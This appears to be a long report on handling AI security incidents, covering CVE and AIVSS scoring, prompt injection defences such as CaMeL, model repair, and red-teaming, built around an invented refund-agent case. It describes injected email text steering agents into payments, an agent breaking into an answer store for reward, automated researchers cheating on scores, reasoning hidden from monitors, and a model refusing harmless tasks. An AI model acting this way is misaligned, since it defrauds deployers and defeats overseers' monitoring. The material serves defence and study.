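Companies often set repair deadlines by severity, so the deadline can depend on which data supplier they use. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists EchoLeak as critical, while Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists it as high. Intruder displays both scores on one page. Such disagreements also occur outside AI. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2025) appears to show 82.2% agreement between Microsoft's scoring choices and NIST's as of July 2025.

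### Whether a jailbreak can have a CVE number

EchoLeak got a number because the attack exposed data in a particular product. Many people in security hold that a jailbreak, or a model's general susceptibility to injection, is a different matter. Their argument has four premises:

1. A CVE entry identifies a particular fault in a particular product that lets someone violate a security policy.
2. A user who jailbreaks a model gets text that the developer didn't want it to write, but nobody loses data, service or control of a system.
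3. Every language model gives way to some jailbreaks and injections, so the susceptibility belongs to the technology and not to one product.
4. Customers use an entry to find the affected version and install a corrected one, but a tendency in the weights of a hosted model has neither.

If all four are right, a CVE entry for a jailbreak would identify nothing in particular and help nobody.

The first premise is a fair account of what the catalogue is for. The second holds for a chatbot that only writes text. If it writes a phishing email, the email may harm its recipient, but the chatbot's own security is intact. The premise fails if a company relies on the model's refusals to protect something. Suppose the refund agent can read every customer's order, and only its system prompt restricts it to showing customers their own. A customer who gets it to show someone else's order has breached confidentiality.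 Even so, recording the flaw as a missing access check in the application is more useful than recording it as a jailbreak of the model, because the retailer can add the check.

The third premise confuses a type of flaw with its instances. Any program that builds database commands from users' text is at risk of injection, yet thousands of CVE entries describe particular programs that allowed it. A companion catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), records the types. Microsoft filed EchoLeak under CWE-74, a general type for injection, and since late 2024 the catalogue has also included CWE-1427, for untrusted input in a language model's prompt. Programmers can remove a database injection completely, while a model stays open to other wordings after each repair. That difference affects how long a repair lasts, but EchoLeak was still a particular flaw that let an outsider read a company's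 files.

EchoLeak is also a counterexample to the fourth premise. Its entry lists no version number and is tagged as covering a service that runs only on the supplier's computers. Customers had nothing to install, but they learned that their data had been at risk and could check their own logs. The premise is even weaker for models whose weights anyone can download, such as the one Hugging Face used to analyse its break-in, because the weights are a file that doesn't change and an entry can identify it exactly.

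The argument therefore justifies leaving out a jailbreak that produces only text, but not an injection that crosses an identifiable boundary in a product. Membership inference and similar weaknesses still have no suitable catalogue. Fazelnia and colleagues propose a separate database for them, with its own "AI-CVE" numbers and 15 fields per entry, including the model's details, the root cause and the conditions for an attack. They argue that existing catalogues suit static faults in code but lack support for flaws that arise from data or behaviour. This seems too sweeping for design flaws, since EchoLeak went through the ordinary catalogues, but it fairly describes weaknesses in the weights.

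A separate database would be expensive to maintain because models change and old entries would need regular reassessment. Fazelnia and colleagues, who propose this reassessment, acknowledge that it would take computing resources and that it is difficult to choose how often to do it. Judgements about severity can also differ widely. In their sample entry, they rate membership inference at 9.0 because the attack exposes confidential information and affects many applications. Under CVSS 3.1, one could reasonably judge that the attack is complex, that the attacker needs an account and that the loss of confidentiality is low, which gives a score of 3.1. Even with a high loss of confidentiality, as in the hospital example, the score is only 5.3.

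### OWASP's score for agents

CVSS describes a flaw with little regard for what the surrounding system can do with it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, is working on a supplement called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026) announced the latest version on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

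AIVSS starts from the flaw's score under CVSS version 4.0. That version drops the judgement about scope and rates the impact on the vulnerable system separately from the impact on others. Raters then give the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors and add them up. A threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated it and 0.50 if it is only theoretical. A mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The calculation has two steps:

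Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier
AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift adds part of the difference between the CVSS score and 10. The final score reaches 10 if an agent has all ten factors at 1 and the flaw is under attack, and it stays at the CVSS score if a system has none of the factors.

For the refund agent, the flaw is that a customer's email can trigger a wrong refund. The attack comes over the network, is simple, and needs no privileges or help from an employee. The harness caps each refund at $200, so a rater could call the impact on integrity low, which gives a CVSS 4.0 score of 6.9. The factors might look like this:

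| Factor | The refund agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Pays without an employee's approval | 1.0 |
| Tools | Can look up orders and pay capped refunds | 0.5 |
| Natural language | Emails directly drive its actions | 1.0 |
| Context | Uses a few signals, such as the order | 0.5 |
| Variable behaviour | Answers vary, but within firm limits | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Logs exist, but explain only part of a decision | 0.5 |
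| Persistence | Keeps notes between conversations | 1.0 |
| Changing identity | Always uses the same account | 0 |
| Other agents | Works alone | 0 |
| Self-modification | Cannot change its tools or prompt | 0 |

The factors add up to 5.0. Fraudsters have already used the flaw, so the threat multiplier is 1.00:

Uplift = (10 − 6.9) × 0.5 × 1.00 = 1.55
AIVSS without safeguards = 6.9 + 1.55 = 8.45, which rounds to 8.5
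AIVSS with partial safeguards = 8.45 × 0.83 = 7.01, which rounds to 7.0

Both results are in the high band (7.0 to 8.9), although the CVSS score alone was medium. The uplift shows that the retailer can reduce the risk by changing the agent as well as by fixing the flaw. OWASP recommends restricting autonomy, tools or memory when the uplift is large compared with the CVSS score.

The weights are much harder to defend. All ten factors count equally, so for the refund agent a half-step in opacity adds the same 0.155 points as a half-step in tools, even though an agent with broad payment rights can empty an account, while poor logs make an incident harder to investigate. OWASP doesn't justify the equal weights with data, and it calls the lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, provisional and intends to adjust it as companies report results.

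The highest possible score before mitigation is 10, so the 0.67 factor for strong safeguards limits the final score to 6.7, which is in the medium band. A rater who overestimates the safeguards can therefore move a catastrophic flaw down two bands with one choice.

The scheme also counts some facts several times. The $200 cap lowers the refund agent's CVSS score, its tools score and its score for variable behaviour, and it is the main reason to claim partial safeguards. If the retailer removes the cap, the CVSS score rises to 8.7, the factors add up to 6.0, and the result without safeguards is 9.5. The cap is a good safeguard and should lower the result, but the 2.5-point reduction comes from four overlapping judgements.

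In OWASP's ten worked examples, the CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, with three medium and one low. After the uplift, seven examples are critical and three are high, which is little help to a team that has to choose what to repair first. A real company's results would be more varied, because OWASP picked serious scenarios and assumed no safeguards. Two careful raters could also disagree about a score. In one example, an agent gets the full score for self-modification because an attacker gradually shifts its goal, although the published criteria reserve that score for agents that can alter their tools, control flow or code.

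OWASP itself warns against averaging the scores or reading anything into small differences. It treats 9.4 and 9.7 as equally urgent.

Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, doubts that most companies can use the scheme, because it requires a published CVE and deep knowledge of the agent, which the developer is more likely to have than the company that deploys it. He also thinks the scores go out of date too quickly. By his count, OpenAI's coding tool Codex had 555 stable releases between January and mid-July 2026, compared with 115 for the Chrome browser. If 3% of the Codex releases changed the risk, a company would have to score the same flaw at least 15 times in that period.

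The objection about CVE numbers goes too far. OWASP's examples are invented scenarios without CVE numbers, and a retailer can score a flaw in its own agent the same way. The figure of three in a hundred is an assumption. Westcott's point about effort is convincing, though. EchoLeak, probably the best-known flaw of its kind, was scored under CVSS 3.1, so it can't go into the AIVSS formula until someone works out a CVSS 4.0 score. Westcott works for Spektion, which sells a competing approach based on watching software as it runs.

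### Microsoft's ratings and decision trees

Microsoft's Security Response Center uses a simpler scheme that groups AI flaws by what the attacker achieves, such as manipulating a model's output, tampering with the model or inferring something about its training data, and rates them critical, important, moderate or low. The rating of an injection depends mainly on whether the attacker can access another user's data or act with that user's authority, and whether the victim has to do anything. A manipulated answer that only the attacker sees is rated low or falls outside the scheme.

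EchoLeak is critical on this scale because it exposed someone else's data without a click. The refund flaw would probably rank near the top too, because the fraudster acts with the retailer's authority and no employee has to help. Two raters are more likely to agree on such questions than on ten half-point factors. But the rating depends little on whether the agent can pay out $200 or $200,000, because Microsoft designed it to sort reports about its own products, not to estimate a customer's losses.

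CISA uses a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which leads to an action instead of a number. For EchoLeak, CISA recorded no known exploitation, an attack that someone could automate, and total technical impact. The company that uses the product adds how important the affected system is to its work, then follows the tree to a decision to act at once or wait for the next scheduled update. OWASP is drafting a version of SSVC for agents, to be used alongside AIVSS. For a retailer with one agent and a small security team, a decision tree is probably more useful than a numerical score, because staff can see from the answers why the flaw is urgent.

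### Inventories and bills of materials

A severity score is useful only to a company that knows it has the affected product. With Log4Shell, many companies had to search for weeks to find out whether they did. A software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of all the components in a program, makes that search quick.

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list to the model and its data. The proposal by Fazelnia and colleagues includes the model's type, version, creator, licence and architecture, the software it depends on, the source of the training data, and how people labelled and checked that data. It also covers intended uses and environmental effects, which matter less in an emergency.

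For this inventory, the retailer can list the harness and its software libraries, the name of the rented model, the policy pages, the tools and the keys. It probably doesn't know what data the provider trained the model on, so if someone reports that a public dataset contained poisoned examples, only the provider can say whether the model is affected. The retailer should ask for a contract that requires the provider to answer such questions. The agent's memory and system prompt change too often for a list that staff update once a quarter, so the inventory should say where the dated copies are.

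Automatic scanners are an incomplete substitute. Expel checked whether three large scanning products could detect the most pressing flaws in ten AI tools. The scanners covered all of these flaws in Langflow and in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, but only 22% in Hugging Face's software and 44% in Anthropic's Claude tools. These percentages rest on few checks. Expel examined three flaws for most tools, so three scanners gave nine possible matches, and 22% means two of the nine. The figures are also low partly because Expel considered only one of the categories in which one vendor publishes its checks. They are still a good reason not to treat a clean scan as proof that a company has no vulnerable AI software.

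### Less help from the national database

Scanners and inventories also depend on the NVD. A new CVE entry may contain only a one-sentence description. NIST's staff then add a severity score, the type of weakness and standard names for the affected products, a process called enrichment. The standard names let a program match the entry to a company's inventory.

In April 2026, NIST cut back enrichment because it couldn't keep up with the number of new entries. It now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to exploit and flaws in software that federal agencies use or that the government classes as critical. Other entries still appear in the database but may not be enriched. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the supplier has provided one.

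For AI tooling, the effect probably varies by product. A Langflow flaw that attackers already exploit still qualifies, but a flaw in a small library that a retailer downloaded to connect its refund agent to its mail service may not. A scanner that relies on the NVD's product names could then miss that flaw. The retailer can reduce this risk by following the security announcements of each project in its inventory. It could also match entries by package name, which works only if the inventory includes the libraries that other libraries depend on.

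Second opinions such as the NVD's 7.5 for EchoLeak will also become rarer. Companies will have fewer conflicting scores to sort out, but they will depend more on suppliers' judgements about their own products. EchoLeak's supplier scored the flaw higher than the NVD did, so suppliers do not necessarily play down their own flaws. A company can still recalculate a score from its vector and check whether the disputed choices fit its own situation.

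### How often attackers exploit AI-related flaws

Expel tracked more than 1,250 CVE entries for the products of 50 AI vendors and found evidence of exploitation for about 52 of them (4.2%). Most of the entries therefore don't need an emergency response.

Expel's 4.2% includes flaws with published demonstrations or high predictions of future exploitation, as well as those with reports of real attacks, so the share that criminals have used may be smaller. The count may also be incomplete. For ten tools, a table lists 33 flaws with such evidence out of 770, but nine of the tools have exactly three each, which looks more like a list of the top three than a full count. The totals are also inconsistent, with 82 entries for the LangChain framework in the table and 55 in the text.

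The evidence for individual flaws is firmer. CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and on 25 March 2026 it added CVE-2026-33017, which let outsiders inject code into Langflow. A company running Langflow on an internet-facing server should install the corrected version before calculating an AIVSS score.

Predictions of exploitation need more care. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. On 16 November 2026, it gave EchoLeak a probability of about 7%, higher than 94% of all entries. Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its servers 18 months earlier, so no customer could still be running an old version. Staff who prioritize by EPSS alone would put EchoLeak near the top of their list even though they have nothing to install.

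All these figures cover only flaws with a CVE number. They would not include the attack on the refund agent, because the flaw was in the retailer's own design, and they would usually omit a jailbreak that produces only text. A low rate of exploitation among flaws with CVE numbers is therefore weak evidence of how often fraudsters send hidden instructions to agents. The retailer will get a better estimate by searching its own email for such instructions.

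## Repairing a model and returning it to service

The agent can keep answering questions while employees pay refunds by hand. Before restoring the agent's access to the refund tool, the retailer needs a lasting repair and good evidence that the repair works.

Once a company patches conventional software, the old attack fails every time. Willison (2025) points out that a programmer who forgot to separate commands from data in one database query can restore full protection by correcting the mistake.

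When a flaw is in a model's weights, developers can make bad outputs less likely, but they usually can't rule them out. If a repair stops 99% of attempts, a fraudster who sends 300 emails can still expect about three payments.

### Seven kinds of repair

The times in the table are rough estimates and don't include testing.

| Repair | Time | What it covers | Side effects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
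| Changed system prompt | Minutes to hours | Misunderstandings; attacks only in part | Different answers to unrelated questions | Restore the old text |
| Input or output filter | Hours to days | Attacks that resemble known ones | Blocks some honest requests | Switch it off |
| Reduced tool permissions | Minutes to days | Misuse of the removed permission, whatever the cause | Work goes back to employees | Grant the permission again |
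| Redesign that keeps untrusted text away from decisions | Weeks to months | Attacks that need to add or change an action | A less flexible agent that may cost more to run | Return to the old design, if it still works with the other systems |
| Fine-tuning | Hours to weeks | The trained behaviour and, with luck, similar ones | May weaken other abilities | Load the earlier weights |
| Retraining on cleaned data | Weeks to months for a large model | Poisoned data and the backdoors it caused, if staff find all of it | Small changes in behaviour everywhere | Load the earlier weights, which still have the flaw |
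| Retirement | A day to switch off, months to replace | Everything the model did | Loss of the service | Restart from stored weights and settings |

Changing the prompt is easy, but it is a weak defence against attackers. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared defences on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking and travel tasks while some of the text they read contains injections. Without a defence, 54.5% of the attacks succeeded. Repeating the user's request in the prompt lowered this to 29.9%. The paper's own filter, which has a language model clean the text first, let no attacks through with GPT-4.1.

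These were fixed attacks, however, and filters do worse when attackers adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a filter called PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks, but 28% of adaptive attacks succeeded against an agent running GPT-4o-mini. With PIGuard or another filter, ProtectAI, agents also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because the filters removed harmless text that the agents needed.

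Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on selected examples, can make the model more resistant to injection. But Shi and colleagues left one such defence out of their comparison because the model had become worse at following instructions even when nobody attacked it.

Retraining makes sense when the training data was bad, but if staff miss some of the poisoned records, the new model may learn the same backdoor.

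The refund agent's permissions should be reduced first, because this also protects against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. If the agent can't choose which account receives a refund, no prompt can make it send money to a new account.

### Whether anyone can fully repair prompt injection

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in present models. Its author is David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research. A language model only predicts the next word fragment, so developers who train it to favour the right instructions, or who mark which text is data, are adding a distinction that the technology itself lacks.

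He therefore compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". A company should assume that an attacker can do anything the agent's tools allow, and should limit those tools with rules that don't depend on a model. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may be unsuitable for a language model. He also recommends a principle from an online discussion, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person.

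OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a model to search for successful prompt injections against its browser agent. One was an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and released it to all Atlas users. The company still considers prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The article gives no attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the repair helped.

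The argument is a convincing reason not to expect a guarantee from the model, but it doesn't show that the failure rate must stay high. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) ran 949 attack cases against each of five undefended models. The attacks succeeded in 36% of cases against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. The paper warns against reading these results as immunity, since other researchers have used adaptive attacks to break every leading model they tested. A retailer that caps refunds at $200 can tolerate a low failure rate, but a bank that lets an agent move millions probably can't.

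The argument also concerns only the model, so a company may still be able to build a system in which a successful injection does little harm.

### How CaMeL limits an injected instruction

CaMeL is a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. They accept that an attacker can fool a model, and they restrict what the attacker gains by it. For the refund agent, it would work like this:

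1. A planning model reads only the retailer's instruction and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program: read the email, extract the order number and the complaint, look up the order, and refund it if the rules allow.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the order number and the complaint.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks security policies before each tool call. One policy could forbid payments to an account number that came from an email.

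The planning model never receives the hidden sentence in the kettle email, so the sentence can't add a payment to the program. But the hidden sentence can still make the quarantined model return a false complaint. If the program takes the account number from the email, only a policy will stop the payment.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this defence without policies, in systems where one agent delegates work to others, and the average share of successful attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, the share that agents completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but it also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of their five models.

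Other tests found a larger drop in completed tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own defence completed 59. The developers of that defence had an interest in the result and had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test. CaMeL's performance depends heavily on set-up, because its planning model writes its program before it sees any tool's output. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output format to get reasonable results.

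CaMeL's policies provide much of its protection, but they also greatly reduce the number of tasks it completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with the policies off. With them on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. The 0.2% that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured without policies is therefore a poor guide to attacks that change data without adding a step. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the median task took about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output with CaMeL as without a defence.

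CaMeL can't help much when a user tells an agent to do whatever a document says. In two of the reruns for *The LLMbda Calculus*, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a loop that turned each instruction into an action. CaMeL's developers had found a similar case involving a document with payment instructions, which they consider outside the threats their design is meant to stop. Vague requests are also risky without CaMeL. Ma and colleagues' fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the request left the choice of action to outside text, and 43% to 64% of the time when it named the action.

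The protection can also fail when one agent passes information to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The main agent summarised the records and included the summary in its instructions to a notification agent, which then emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The researchers' repair sends instructions and data between agents separately. It stopped the remaining attacks in their benchmark but reduced the share of tasks completed by another 3.2 percentage points.

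There is good evidence that CaMeL is secure, but how much it reduces an agent's usefulness depends heavily on the task. The refund agent follows nearly the same steps for every email, so it should lose less usefulness than a general assistant would. The retailer could also have a programmer write those steps once, instead of a model planning them each time.

### Fine-tuning by automated researchers

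If the flaw is in the weights, someone has to find a training method that removes it without damaging the rest of the model. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that does this for problems such as sycophancy and jailbreaks. A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used agents running Claude Opus 4.8.

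Alignment failures are behaviours that conflict with what a model's developers intended. The study covered ten: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, concealed uncertainty and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the model, and the agent shared the result with the others before trying again. The score combined three to five public benchmarks and dropped to zero if any benchmark failed to improve. The program disqualified methods that clearly harmed mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.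 The agents never saw the test questions and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten failures, on a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimized for. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the original size. The method reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete set-up closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

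Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on a method. The researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing a score, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it overstates how good that method is. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The results are stronger evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for about $4 an hour than that they are better researchers.

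In an encouraging early test on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training examples for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version then scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

The agents can only repair what someone can measure, and a newly discovered flaw has no benchmark. The title of the study's paper version is more cautious and describes the results better, saying that automated researchers can mitigate "well-characterized" failures. Anthropic notes that the study didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training. Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*,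 worry more about honest mistakes. When research is hard to judge, automated work could contain systematic errors that nobody notices, leading developers to wrongly believe that a model is safe.

### Checking that a repair works

Staff should first replay the incident on both the old and the repaired version. If the old version no longer fails, the test no longer reproduces the incident, and a clean result for the repaired version isn't evidence that the repair worked. If the old version still fails, its failure rate determines how many replays the repaired version needs. At a rate of 1%, for example, 299 replays give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the repair had no effect.

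They then need variants of the attack, because a repair may work only against the exact version that led to it. When Chen and colleagues' agents optimized for a single benchmark, the result didn't generalize. For the refund agent, someone who hasn't worked on the repair should write new emails with different wording, in other languages, and with the hidden text in an attachment or an order note. None of these emails should go into the training examples or the filter before the test.

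Regression checks show whether the repair has made other behaviour worse. They are needed because an agent that refuses every request would pass any test of resistance to attack. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognized that the benchmark was about attacks. The retailer should run a large sample of ordinary emails through both versions and count correct answers, wrong refusals and emails passed to an employee.

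The test sample has to be large enough to detect a meaningful drop in performance. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the original model's. Suppose the refund agent handles 96% of ordinary emails correctly before a repair and 92% afterwards. At 2,000 emails a day, that is 80 more errors daily. With 200 test emails, the intervals are roughly 93% to 99% before the repair and 88% to 96% after it, so they overlap and the repair would pass. With 1,000 test emails, they are roughly 95% to 97% and 90% to 94%, and the repair would fail.

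### Conditions for a restart

The Key Practices set conditions for restarting agents after a control incident. According to National Law Review, developers should rebuild the system from verified copies of the weights, harness, software images and tool settings. They should repair or report every vulnerability the agent exploited. Before restarting, they should check that monitoring, logging, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown work, and replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. They should also record the decision to restart and the risk they have accepted. The Vanguard USA adds that work should resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk.

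Incidents during training need extra care because the developer's response may also affect what the model learns. The agencies ask for "training-safe recovery", which must neither reinforce the behaviour behind the incident nor make future misconduct harder to detect.

Training can accidentally reinforce bad behavior. One of OpenAI's agents got full credit for a task after it broke into the place where the answer was stored. If a developer fixes that vulnerability but continues training from the latest checkpoint, the model keeps whatever it learned from the reward. It would be safer to return to a checkpoint from before the break-in, remove the affected attempts from the training data and repair the environment.

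Punishing the behaviour can teach the model to hide it. Suppose a monitor reads the model's reasoning trace, and the developer lowers the reward whenever the trace mentions a break-in. The model might stop breaking in, or it might continue and leave the plan out of the trace. In either case the monitor would find no mention of a break-in, and the training would appear to have worked. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping at least one monitor out of training and by checking what the model did on the network, whatever its trace contains.

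### Repairing the refund agent

Repairs to the refund agent must address both the false approvals in its memory and the hidden text that directs refunds to new accounts. The counts in this example are invented.

In the first two days, programmers reduce what the agent can do. They move approvals to a list that only employees can edit, and staff delete every memory note that came from an email. The refund tool no longer accepts an account number. It pays only the card the customer used for the order, once per order, up to the purchase price or $200, whichever is lower.

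Over the next two weeks, they redesign the rest. A model without tools reads the email and fills in a form with the order number and one of six reasons for the refund. Ordinary code checks the form against the order and decides whether to pay. This roughly follows David C's principle, because an email now gives its sender little more power than a customer has on the retailer's refund page.

Staff then replay the email that relied on the false memory note. The old version pays in 60 of 300 replays and the new one in none. The two emails with the hidden sentence also no longer cause a payment to a new account. A colleague writes 40 variants, and staff run each 50 times. None of the 2,000 runs results in a payment to a new account, because the code now prevents it. But in 12 runs, hidden text changes the reason for the refund from "changed my mind" to "arrived broken", which lets the customer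 keep the kettle as well as the refund. The retailer decides to accept this, because a customer could get the same result by lying about the reason without hidden text.

On 1,000 ordinary emails, the share that the agent handles without an employee falls from 96% to 94%. Most of the difference comes from people who returned a gift or whose card has expired. At 2,000 emails a day, employees get about 40 more cases, which take about two hours and 40 minutes at four minutes each.

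Before the restart, the retailer issues a new refund key, triggers a test alarm, checks that the log records a rejected payment, and revokes a spare key to make sure revocation works. For the first week it limits the agent to five refunds an hour of at most $50 each, which caps losses at $250 an hour instead of $6,000. The manager with authority to accept the remaining risk signs this record:

| What can still go wrong | Possible loss | How staff would notice | When to stop or test again |
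|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text changes the reason for a refund | Up to $200 per order | Weekly count of "arrived broken" claims | The count doubles |
| Someone enters another customer's order number | Up to $200, paid to that customer's card | The customer gets an automatic notice of the refund | Two cases in a month |
| The agent reveals order details in a reply | A privacy breach, hard to price | The harness holds replies to any address not on the order | Any confirmed case: remove the email tool |
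| The provider changes the model | Unknown until staff test it | Advance notice under the contract | Repeat all tests before switching |

The 12 changed reasons amount to 0.6% of the test runs, but the record shouldn't present that figure as a forecast. A fraudster who keeps refining the wording could succeed much more often, so the retailer relies on the limit per order and the weekly count to contain the loss.

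## Adversarial testing as a routine

The retailer tested its repaired refund agent against the attacks that had already worked and close variants of them. The next fraudster may try a different attack, and the provider may change the model. Companies therefore repeat adversarial testing, or red teaming, on a schedule and after changes.

Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed recent industry cases and the research literature and found that it remained unclear what the term "red teaming" covers. They think the practice can be valuable, but that offering it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A provider's statement that it has red-teamed a model therefore gives a buyer little information, and the buyer should ask who attacked which version and for how long.

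### Red teaming and related tests

| Method | What the testers do | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark evaluation | Run a fixed set of tasks and compare scores | Put the same 1,000 emails through two models |
| Penetration test | Try to break into a company's systems during an agreed period | Try to steal the refund key from the server |
| Red teaming | Imitate a particular attacker or user and look for any route to a harmful result | Try to get a refund and keep the kettle |
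| Bug bounty | Outsiders search when they like, and the company pays for valid reports | Pay a researcher who gets the agent to reveal someone else's order |

The methods overlap, and the best published account of how they fit together is Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). It describes more than 80 operations that the company's AI red team had carried out by October 2024. It points out that benchmarks make models easy to compare but measure only harms that somebody has already defined. Red teaming takes much more human work but can find new kinds of harm, which can then be added to benchmarks.

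Some of the flaws they found were in ordinary software rather than in a model. In one operation, an AI video-processing application used an outdated component, and a crafted file could have given an attacker access to internal systems. Testers who only exchange messages with a chatbot would miss this kind of flaw.

Their paper describes the team's experience. It doesn't count the flaws the team found or compare products that were red teamed with products that weren't, so it is better evidence of how to organise red teaming than of how much red teaming reduces risk.

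### One test cycle

A cycle starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, and what they know and can do. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with the possible damage and work backwards to what could cause it. The retailer's worst outcomes include refunds for goods that customers keep and messages that reveal another customer's address. The obvious attacker is a fraudster with an email account and a real order. Microsoft's team also imitates ordinary users, because harmful output is probably worse when nobody tried to provoke it. The retailer should therefore also test with a long, angry and confusing email from an honest customer.

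Next, the retailer writes down the scope and rules of the test. Testers may attack a copy of the agent that has invented customers, a dummy refund tool and a mail server that delivers nothing externally. They may not touch the live payment account or the provider's servers. The document also names who can stop the test.

The attacker's budget covers attempts, time, computing power and knowledge. One budget might allow 100 emails from someone who has read the public refund policy, and another might represent a former employee who also knows the system prompt. Small budgets can make a system look safer than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that raising the usual caps on computing power changes which tasks AI agents can solve. The finding concerns agents' abilities in general, but it also applies when a company uses an agent as its automated attacker.

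People and programs then make the attempts. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, and that the most effective attacks often combine weaknesses in several parts of a system. People are good at finding such combinations, which programs can then vary and repeat. Microsoft has published a tool for this called PyRIT. The retailer could have two employees spend three days looking for promising attacks and then let a program try hundreds of variants overnight.

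The attempts should cover every language customers write in. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other languages, although the safety training was only in English. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't know whether this holds for languages with less training data.

After grading, staff triage the confirmed failures. They first check whether the same failure is possible in the live system. If it is, they search the logs for real cases and restrict the agent before planning a repair. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. This separation keeps testers from grading their own repairs, but it works only if each failure has an owner and a deadline.

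Staff turn each confirmed attack into a regression test, which they rerun to see whether the failure has come back. They save the exact input, the state of the agent's memory, the versions of the model and prompt, and the number of times the attack succeeded. They should withhold some of these tests from the engineers who repair the agent, so that nobody tunes the agent to pass them.

The last step is deciding what to repeat after each change:

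| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | All saved attacks and a large sample of ordinary emails |
| Staff edit the system prompt | All saved attacks and a smaller sample of ordinary emails |
| The agent gets a new tool or wider permissions | A new threat model and new attempts by people |
| The agent reads a new source | Injections placed in that source |
| Nothing for six months | New attempts by people, because attackers have had time to learn |

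Microsoft used repeated rounds of attack and repair, which it calls break-fix cycles, on its Phi-3 models. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds because a repair can create a new weakness. They don't expect the work to end, and they aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker can gain from it.

### Errors in grading

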